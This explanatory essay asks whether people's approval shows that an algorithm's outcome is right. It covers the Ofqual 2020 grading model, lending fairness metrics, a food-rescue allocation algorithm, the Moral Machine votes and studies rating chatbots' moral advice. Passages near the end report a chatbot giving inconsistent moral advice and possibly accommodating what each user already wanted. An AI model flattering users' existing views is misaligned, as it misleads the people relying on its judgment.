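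Suppose a chemistry teacher ranked 20 students and gave the top five an A. If the model predicted that 10% of the group would get an A, the top two kept theirs and the next three got a B. For a group this size, with similar numbers in past years, the model used only the teacher's ranking, not the teacher's grades.

Ofqual standardised the grades because teachers had been generous. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Such predictions can each be reasonable and still be too high in total. If ten students would each get an A on a good day and a B on a bad one, and six of them would have a good day, a teacher who predicts ten As predicts four too many. Schools also differed in how generous they were, so leaving the grades unstandardised would have been unfair to students whose teachers were strict.

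The model lowered 39.1% of 718,276 A-level grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. The table shows how the national results would have compared with the previous year's.

| | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exams in 2019** | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| **Ofqual's model, 2020** | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| **Teachers' grades, 2020** | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |

Students received the model's grades on 13 August, and an outcry followed. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study of the students affected, the grades "did not command public confidence". Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the grades, and each student got the teacher's grade wherever it was higher than the model's. At least 37.7% of the final grades must therefore have been an A or above, about 1.5 times the share in 2019.

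### What the protest showed

Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) reports that the outcry was about the nearly 40% of grades that the model had lowered. This figure follows almost entirely from the decision to keep national results close to those of earlier years. The gap between teachers' grades and the model's was 5.0 percentage points at A*, 10.1 at A or above, 11.1 at B or above, 9.0 at C or above, 4.1 at D or above and 1.5 at E or above. These gaps add up to 40.8 points, so the teachers' grades were on average 0.41 of a grade higher.

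Any method that produced the same national results by moving students one grade at a time would have had to lower at least 41 of every 100 grades, even if it perfectly predicted how each student would have done in the exam. The number of disappointed students is therefore no evidence that the model lowered the wrong students' grades.

Several possible objections to the model are stronger, and people can check them without considering how many students protested. A student's grade depended on how earlier students at the same school had done. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* examines the students most at risk from this, the extremely able ones at schools with average intakes. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A* in physics, the model might not give one to a student who deserved it.

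The model also gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had few candidates in a subject, because past results are a poor guide to a handful of students. For the smallest groups, it used teachers' grades alone. As a result, the share of students with an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction in Latin, but only 0.4 points higher in mathematics. Ofqual had considered lowering other students' grades to balance this out, but decided not to because students in large classes would then have received lower grades than their own record justified.

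The effect on poorer students was less clear. Schools Week reports that standardisation reduced the share of the poorest students with a C or above by 10.42 percentage points, compared with 8.34 among the best-off. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that better-off students lost more at A and A*. Both are true, but neither shows whether the reductions were fair, since teachers may have overestimated one group more than the other.

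Nobody sat the exams, so there were no real results to compare the grades with. Ofqual had tested its approach on data from 2019, and in 51 of 55 subjects it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result. But 96.4% of the model's grades in 2020 were also within one grade of the teachers', so a test with this tolerance could hardly distinguish the two sets of grades, and most of the affected students were protesting about a difference of one grade.

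### What the acceptance showed

The return to teachers' grades calmed the protest, but this is weak evidence that the new grades were fairer. Every student kept the higher of two grades, so nobody had a lower grade than on results day. Getting a favourable outcome would alone lead students to prefer that rule, whether or not the teachers' grades were accurate.

The new rule also disadvantaged some students, but they were harder to identify. Suppose two equally good students apply for the same university place. One gets a B because her teacher followed the instructions strictly, while the other gets an A from a more generous teacher. The student with the B gets no letter saying that an algorithm lowered her grade, and she may never learn that the other teacher was more generous. Standardisation was meant to prevent such differences, and the students who would have gained most from it had little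 reason to demonstrate for it.

The reversal may still have been right. A model that gives an able student a lower grade because of her school's past results wrongs her in a way that a teacher's generous grading does not, and many people think withholding a deserved grade is worse than awarding an undeserved one. This argument is about which mistakes are worse, so it would be just as strong if the protest had been smaller.

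### When measures of fairness conflict

Better data would not have fully settled the dispute over grades, because the two sides partly wanted different things. Disputes over the formal definitions of fairness that computer scientists use can be hard to settle for the same reason.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. In group A, the bank's model approves 48 of the 60 who would repay and 8 of the 40 who wouldn't. The table shows the results of three levels of strictness the bank could apply to group B.

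| | Approved | Approved applicants who repay | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 56 | 86% | 20% |
| **Group B, equal error rates** | 38 | 63% | 20% |
| **Group B, equal repayment rates** | 14 | 86% | 60% |
| **Group B, equal approval rates** | 56 | 50% | 7% |

With the first option, the bank refuses 20% of the applicants in each group who would repay and approves 20% of those who wouldn't. But it approves fewer people from group B, and those it approves default more often. With the second, approved applicants default equally often in both groups, but the bank refuses 18 of the 30 applicants in group B who would repay. The third gives both groups the same number of loans, but half of group B's loans go to people who can't repay them.

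Each option makes the groups equal in one column and unequal in the other two. The conflict arises because the groups repay at different rates, so more careful programming can't remove it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) conclude from earlier proofs of such conflicts that a person must decide which definition an algorithm should use.

It can also be unclear whether the difference between groups is real. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known American court dataset in which 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested. Some of that gap may reflect where the police patrol. Someone who thinks so will object to an algorithm that treats rearrests as a neutral measure of crime.

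### What people choose when asked

If somebody has to choose a definition of fairness, the people it will affect have a good claim to be consulted, but their answers don't point to a single definition. Starke and colleagues reviewed several studies of these views. In one experiment on crime and skin cancer risk, most participants made choices that best fitted equal rates of positive decisions. In another, on criminal justice, people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. Students in a third study couldn't agree on how an algorithm should allocate coursework topics. In another study, people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it.

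People's choices also depend on what they believe caused the inequality. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, recruited partly through a computer science department and data science groups, to rate models for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on the first group was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on the second was right 78%. Participants could rate combined models that were equally accurate for both groups, at 88% or 83%, and one that kept the original gap.

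Participants favoured equal accuracy when they had no information about separate performance or when it was equal. When they saw a gap, they tended to judge the model that preserved it as fairer. This is surprising because a model that was right 88% of the time for everyone would have helped the second group without harming the first. Participants may have taken the gap as a fact about the disease, or doubted that anyone could close it. Either way, their answers combined a value judgment with a guess about the facts, and a developer who relied on their answers would have to check that guess.

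### What the people affected know

Consulting people also brings in facts that developers don't have. Lee and colleagues describe software for setting school start times in Boston, which its developers designed to reduce racial disparities. It did not account for constraints that mattered to the community, and after protests the city did not adopt it. Parents know when their shifts start and who can collect a younger child, so their objections can be right even though they have a stake.

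In England, schools could have told Ofqual about unusual students or a change of teacher. But Dickens reports in *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* that Ofqual would not reveal the full details of its model until results day. It feared that some students would work out their grades early, or worry about grades they had worked out wrongly. Publishing the details in July would have carried those risks, but critics could have examined the rules before anyone knew their final grade. Instead, critics could examine the full rules only when students also knew whether they had won or lost.

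Acceptance also matters in practice because an institution may be unable to use a system that people reject. Starke and colleagues describe a survey in which students who thought an admissions algorithm less fair were more inclined to protest against it. Even if Ofqual's model was more accurate than the teachers, it was useless for university admissions once the government abandoned it.

Lee and colleagues count a policy as legitimate when people "have good reason to support it", so for them, as for Beetham, acceptance alone isn't enough. An employer who gets fewer complaints by attributing refusals to an AI has gained acceptance without giving anyone a better reason to accept the refusals.

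### Judging cases before knowing who gains

Lee and her co-authors tried to collect people's judgements before any particular decision was at stake. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

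Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors took part. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get a donation. The descriptions included the travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the date of the last donation, among other facts. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have suggested the race, sex or age of the people being fed.

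A program learned from these choices how much weight each participant gave to each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed all the stages, ten preferred the program's model and five preferred their own rules.

The final algorithm has 23 such models vote on every donation. Each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher places. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place earns one and third place earns none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one.

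The votes don't count equally. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Most donors gave their own group the lowest weight or tied it for lowest, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member remarked that the charity mostly heard from people who complained.

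Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything)** | 68 | 42 |
| **Median distance** | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| **Median poverty rate where the food went** | 18.3% | 21.6% |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent them to poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. These measurements don't depend on what participants thought of the algorithm, but treating a more even spread as better is a judgement, which might be wrong if a large pantry needs more food than a small one. The test was also a simulation that included only some of the practical constraints staff face.

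The participants said that being consulted made the algorithm seem fairer. This is weaker evidence because they had spent months building it, the researchers paid them, and the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't taken part. One donor called the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A volunteer called it fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

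The method doesn't hide people's interests completely. A pantry manager could favour poverty as a criterion because she knows her own neighbourhood is poor. But she can't favour her own pantry by name, and her rule will also help every other pantry in a poor area. Her answer is therefore better evidence of what she thinks is right in general than her view of whether a donation that has just gone elsewhere was fair.

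*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI systems built from many people's models could let those models vote on decisions in the same way, though the paper's own systems remain under central control.

The result of any such vote depends on who takes part. Nearly all the participants in Pittsburgh were white, and the people who ate the food had no vote. Staff at the pantries and shelters represented them, because the charity had no contact details for these people and Lee and colleagues thought the people knew too little about how the deliveries worked.

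## Votes and ratings on moral questions

Researchers built models of 23 people in Pittsburgh to predict how each would vote on where surplus food should go. Some of the same researchers tried a similar method, with 1.3 million voters, on the harder question of whom a self-driving car should spare if it can't avoid killing someone. No answer key or measurement can settle that question. Finding out what people approve of is much easier, so people may treat approval as the answer.

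### Forty million choices about a crash

The votes came from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Visitors saw drawings of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. In one dilemma, the car could hit three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

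The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many would die, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which compares choices across many randomly varied combinations. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = share of young groups spared − share of elderly groups spared

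Over millions of dilemmas, young and elderly characters are about equally likely to be passengers or to be crossing illegally, so these factors cancel out. The rate at which visitors spared the young was 0.49 higher than the rate at which they spared the elderly. Since the car always spared exactly one of the two groups, visitors must have spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%.

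Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people crossing legally. They had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters: a Western one of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women than the other two.

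People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. If local approval made an outcome right, it would be right to program a car to give a homeless person's life less weight in an unequal country than in an equal one. Some moral relativists might accept that, but it would mean that a country's inequality helps to justify treating its people unequally.

### Turning the votes into a rule

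In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed letting such votes decide what a car does. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each. From each visitor's choices, a program estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature of a dilemma, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It then averaged the weights over all visitors. In an emergency, the car would add up the average weights for each option and choose the one with the highest total.

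Suppose a car can spare either one child or two elderly people. One voter gives a child a weight of 5 and an elderly person a weight of 1, so she would spare the child (5 against 2). Two other voters give everyone a weight of 1, so they would spare the elderly pair. The average weights are 2.33 for a child and 1 for an elderly person, so a rule that uses the averages spares the child (2.33 against 2), although two of the three voters disagree.

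Such mismatches seem to be rare. In test dilemmas with two options, the averaged weights gave the same result as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it only measures how often averaging reproduces the simulated vote. Nobody knows how the actual 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the test dilemmas or which answers were right.

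The case for the proposal is that philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, while a car needs a decision in a split second. The car would use the votes only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may be poorly informed or answer carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out.

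Careless clicks probably do cancel out, because they go in every direction. A prejudice that most voters share doesn't.

A vote also depends on moral choices someone must make beforehand. The Moral Machine did not show people's race, presumably because few people would want a car to consider it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race out is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are neither an accurate picture of the culture nor ethically grounded.

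Someone must also decide who counts as a voter. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every visitor equal weight. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses data from the same website but treats each of 137 countries as one voter, so a small country has as much weight as the United States.

### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say directly that a factor shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, offered this option to about half of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% wanted the car to save women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally.

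In their published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording of the first two options mentioned killing one group to save the other, while the wording of the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. One could just as well describe the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had tested a blunter version of the equality option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On the question about men and women, 92.6% of people still chose it. But support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

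The reply also reported data that Awad and colleagues had not published before. After their 13 choices, visitors could use sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 people, the preference for the young remained strong. On the slider comparing men and women, the most common position was equal treatment.

Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices. This may have kept some answers close to those choices, much as showing people a predicted rating for a film shifts the rating they give it. However, more than 99% of people moved at least one slider.

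The two methods therefore disagree about age, and neither is clearly the better measure, but they agree about social status. Visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices, but mostly wanted equal treatment when they used the sliders. A car that followed the votes would favour an executive over a homeless person, against the stated wishes of many voters. Awad and colleagues concede that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on this bias.

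### What the data were for

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving issued ethical rules that prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that this ban clashes with the public's strong preference for sparing the young, but they don't conclude that the commission was wrong. They write that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They still want policymakers to know what the public expects, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repellent.

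Awad and colleagues also warn that their visitors chose to take part, so the data are not conclusive even about what people prefer. Elsewhere they are more ambitious, describing machine ethics as an opportunity to decide as a community what is right and to have machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of such dilemmas to test whether an algorithm is ethical. It points out that three of the experiment's authors also proposed the voting system, so the critics were objecting to a use of the data that some of the researchers had in mind.

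The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argued in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019) that the question on the Moral Machine website is the wrong one. A visitor judges a single crash, but a car's program is a policy that applies to everyone on the road. Someone might choose to spare a child over a pensioner and still object to a city where every car is set to hit pensioners first. In *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), Hubert Etienne opposed any use of the data to set rules for cars and argued that adding up preferences can't produce an ethical decision. Etienne credited the project with making the public aware of the ethics of driverless cars, but thought it had drawn attention away from other moral questions about them.

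Many people also object that such dilemmas rarely happen. Azim Shariff, one of the experiment's authors, told Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road usually raises no ethical problem, but that over millions of journeys it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. This is a good reason to care about how cars distribute risk, but it doesn't show that votes about deaths that are sure to happen are a good guide to small risks, which people may judge differently.

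Researchers have since used the votes to assess chatbots. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave the dilemmas to many models and compared the models' preferences with people's. The table shows the approximate effects, calculated in the same way as the age effect above.

| | People | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparing humans over pets** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Sparing the young over the old** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
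| **Sparing people who obey the law** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Sparing pedestrians over passengers** | 0.1 | more than 0.5 |

These models give age less weight than the voters do. That is a mistake if the votes are the standard, but under the German rule it puts the models closer to the right answer than the public is. Comparing a model with people can show that they differ, but deciding which of them should change requires a moral argument.

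### Advice that people rated above an ethicist's

Several experiments have asked people to rate chatbots' moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates, without saying which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

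In two studies published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT models' moral reasoning with people's. In the first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

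The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that quick readers may have trouble accepting an answer that the columnist, Appiah, reached after long thought. Crowds would then give lower ratings to the answers that require an expert.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this with more qualified judges. They used 20 of Appiah's columns that were newer than the version of GPT-4 they tested, and gave the model one of his replies as an example of his style. Seventeen academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 lay people judged the advice without knowing its source. When the judges rated each piece separately, they rated GPT-4's advice 0.08 standard deviations more useful, a small difference that was not statistically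 significant. When they saw both, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Lay people chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and students 51.3%, but only the lay people's preference was statistically significant.

This answers part of Marcus's objection, since the experts did not prefer Appiah's advice either. But only 11 experts made direct comparisons, and the researchers defined the quality of advice as how useful people found it. The results therefore support the conclusion that people find GPT-4's advice as useful as Appiah's. Calling the advice "high-quality", as the researchers do, assumes that moral advice is good if people find it useful.

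Labeling the advice with its source also affected which advice people chose. In a second study of 642 people, 72.6% said before seeing any advice that they would prefer advice from a human expert. Of those who then saw both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% chose the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without sources.

### What a rating of "correct" can mean

A single score on a moral question doesn't show what the rater meant by it. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her sister about an affair, and the algorithm answers that she should. A person who rates the answer "correct" may mean that they agree with its verdict, that it gives good reasons, that it would help the woman, or that it is true that she ought to tell her sister.

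If both advisers say that she should tell her sister, their verdicts are equally right, and any difference in ratings must come from the reasons or the writing. If they disagree, the raters' preference shows only which verdict is more popular. Appiah's verdict can't settle which is right either, because a thoughtful philosopher can be wrong. The study by Dillion and colleagues measured perceived moral expertise, so it supports claims about that better than it supports headlines about outperforming experts.

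People who seek advice for themselves have a stake in the answer, unlike people who rate other people's dilemmas. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by a large margin of 0.9 to 1 standard deviations. They also found it more inclined to agree with them.

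The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers wrote 65, so people probably rated the AI higher partly because it gave more facts and reasons. But the advice did not measurably change how much people donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences were not significant. The ratings are therefore hard to treat as evidence that the AI improved anyone's decision, though the advice wasn't necessarily bad, since people's plans may already have been fine.

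### From "desired" to "desirable"

John Stuart Mill made the best-known argument from approval to value in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he wanted to show that happiness is desirable. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.

The standard objection, which G. E. Moore made in *Principia Ethica* (1903), is that "visible" means that people can see a thing, but "desirable" means that they ought to desire it, or that it deserves to be desired. People can desire what is bad, so the fact that they desire something proves only that it can be desired. Moral Machine visitors favoured executives over homeless people, which shows that such a preference is possible but not that it is a good one.

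Mill's defenders reply that he offered desire as evidence rather than proof, and had said earlier in the book that nobody can prove ultimate ends in the ordinary sense. It would be strange to call something good for people if nobody who knew it well ever wanted it. On this reading, desire is evidential in the sense used here, and other evidence can outweigh it. Mill also didn't treat all preferences as equally good evidence. To compare two pleasures, he relied on people who had experienced both.

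Mill also had to infer the value of everyone's happiness from each person's desire for her own. Critics say this doesn't follow, and driverless cars illustrate the problem. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers. A car designed around what people want for themselves would therefore differ from one designed around what they approve of for everyone.

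David Hume had described the wider difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case and then suddenly conclude what ought to be, without explaining the step. Consider this argument:

1. Most people would have the car spare the child.
2. Therefore the car ought to spare the child.

People's approval of an algorithm's outcome shows that the outcome is correct only if we add another premise, such as "a self-driving car ought to do what most people would choose". That premise is a moral claim, so it needs a moral defence. Another vote can't provide one, because anyone who doubts that votes settle moral questions will doubt that vote too.

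One defence of the premise is that voting is a fair way for people who disagree to set rules for the roads they share. If so, the vote gives a government a reason to adopt the rule, but the losing side may still be right about the ethics, as after an election. Another defence is that large groups judge moral questions well. This would make the vote evidence of the right answer, but the claim about large groups needs its own support, and the votes on social status count against it.

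### Whose approval might matter

Hume traced moral judgements to the feelings of approval we have when we set aside our own interests and take a more general view. The American philosopher Roderick Firth used a similar idea to define rightness in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Roughly, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no stake in the matter and no disturbing passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

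On this view, a certain kind of approval makes an outcome right, which is one answer to the question Socrates put to Euthyphro. The view also suggests judging actual approval by how close it comes to that ideal. Moral Machine visitors had no personal stake in the invented crashes, and the website told them exactly who would die. But they saw cartoon figures and didn't imagine each person's life, and they weren't consistent about social status. Their approval falls well short of the ideal, though it is closer in some ways than that of someone who has just lost a job to an algorithm.

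Critics doubt that all ideal observers would agree. If two fully informed and impartial observers could differ over whether to spare one child or two pensioners, the definition gives no single answer. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, so people who appeal to one may just be stating their own opinions more confidently.

Harsanyi's informed preference has the same practical problem. It also doesn't settle moral questions, because what a fully informed person wants for himself doesn't determine what he and others owe each other. For moral questions, Harsanyi therefore asked what a person would prefer if he had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Under that test, someone choosing a rule for cars couldn't favour executives just because he is one.

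Reflective equilibrium gives ordinary people's judgements a larger role. John Rawls, who developed the method most fully in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), began with "considered judgements", which exclude those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. We look for principles that explain the considered judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and we continue until they fit together.

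For example, a person may be confident that social status shouldn't affect whom a car spares, and also that the car should spare a child over a very old person. The German ban on personal distinctions fits the first judgement but not the second. They could adopt the principle that a car should save the most years of life, but that principle would also make the car spare a healthy adult over one with a terminal illness. If that seems clearly wrong to them, they have to revise the principle again or give up their judgement about the child.

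On this view, people's moral judgements are the data of moral inquiry, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them just because no instrument can check them. Responses to the Moral Machine could be a starting point, although nobody filtered out the hasty ones. Unlike in a vote, a judgement that nearly everyone shares can still be rejected because it conflicts with more secure ones.

The main objection is that people who start with prejudices may end up with a consistent set of prejudices. Defenders reply that the process should also include rival moral theories and relevant facts, and that every inquiry has to start from existing beliefs. Including those theories and facts makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that two groups with different starting points will reach the same conclusions.

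### Preferences as a target for AI

AI developers face the same dispute when they decide what to train a system to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguished systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. These can conflict. For example, a man may ask for help writing a cruel message to his brother, and prefer it to a kinder one, even though staying on good terms is in his interest and sending the message would be wrong.

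People reasonably disagree about morality, so Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than asking developers to discover the true morality first. One way to find such principles is to ask what people would choose without knowing their own position in society. Another is to look for rules that different traditions already support for their own reasons.

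Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the idea that an AI should satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people often form them on the spot from values they can't rank on a single scale. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For example, we judge accountants partly by professional standards, so an accountant who prepares a false tax return has done a bad job even if the client is delighted.

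Judging outcomes by agreed standards still relies on people's approval of the standards, but this differs from relying on their approval of each outcome. People who agree on standards for accountants beforehand don't know which client will want to cheat, and anyone can later check an accountant's work against the standards, whether or not the client is pleased. But the agreement can also be unjust if some of those affected have no say or are in no position to refuse, so the standards themselves would need moral scrutiny.

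### Checking a moral verdict without an answer key

People can examine the reasons for a moral verdict even when they have no measurement to compare it with. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral judgement to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths problems would reproduce their common mistakes, so it would not be good at maths. The researchers therefore had people judge separately how well an answer identified what mattered in a case, weighed it, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and noticed missing information.

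In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers to published dilemmas, and none of the six AI models did significantly worse than lay people on any of the tasks. GPT-4o did best at identifying what mattered, and the fitted statistical model implies that its answer would beat the human answer about 58% of the time. The published dilemmas already singled out much of what mattered. The second experiment used new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding the important ones.

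MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases, comes with written criteria from professional philosophers for what a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that leading models' essays met roughly 60% to 75% of these criteria. When they asked three leading models to write their own criteria, the models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. The models also raised many relevant points the philosophers had left out.

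Zhu and Lazar conclude that current models are much better at moral reasoning than earlier results suggested. Their evidence is stronger for recognising considerations than for weighing them. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, a higher share than one of the leading models, so the list-writing test may not distinguish well between good and mediocre reasoners. Still, critics can dispute a list of considerations point by point, which they can't do with an average rating.

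Verdicts can also be checked for consistency, which doesn't require agreement on the right answer. Suppose an adviser judges pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the names, and gives opposite verdicts in 30% of the pairs. If each case has one right answer, one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 15% of all the verdicts are wrong. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a minimum requirement for a moral adviser. It reports that ChatGPT did not meet this requirement but still influenced users' judgment.

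The donation experiment contained a similar inconsistency. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a participant in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The gap may be justified, since an adviser can take a person's circumstances into account. But if the AI was only accommodating what each person already wanted, it gave them no independent view, and their high ratings partly reflect approval of their own opinions.

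This can also happen across millions of users. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that on two famous dilemmas, ChatGPT's advice shifted from one version to the next towards whatever produces the best total outcome. It warns that a chatbot that adopts its users' moral leanings may reinforce them. Later surveys of those users would then be a poor check on the chatbot. Consistent advice can also be wrong, as when an adviser always favours the rich.

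Someone can also ask the people whom a rule would put at risk. Although there is evidence that a personal stake distorts judgement, their answers can be useful even if nobody counts them as votes. A pensioner who learns that cars will spare younger people over older ones may explain that she would stop crossing the road to see her friends. Drawings of a crash don't show that harm, and people who don't share her interest can assess it. She may also claim that the rule is unfair, and then its supporters owe her a reason. They could say that she has already had the years that a child would lose, and she could answer that her remaining years matter as much to her as a child's do to the child. Someone who tells a homeless man that a car should hit him because an executive's life is worth more has no similar reply to give him.
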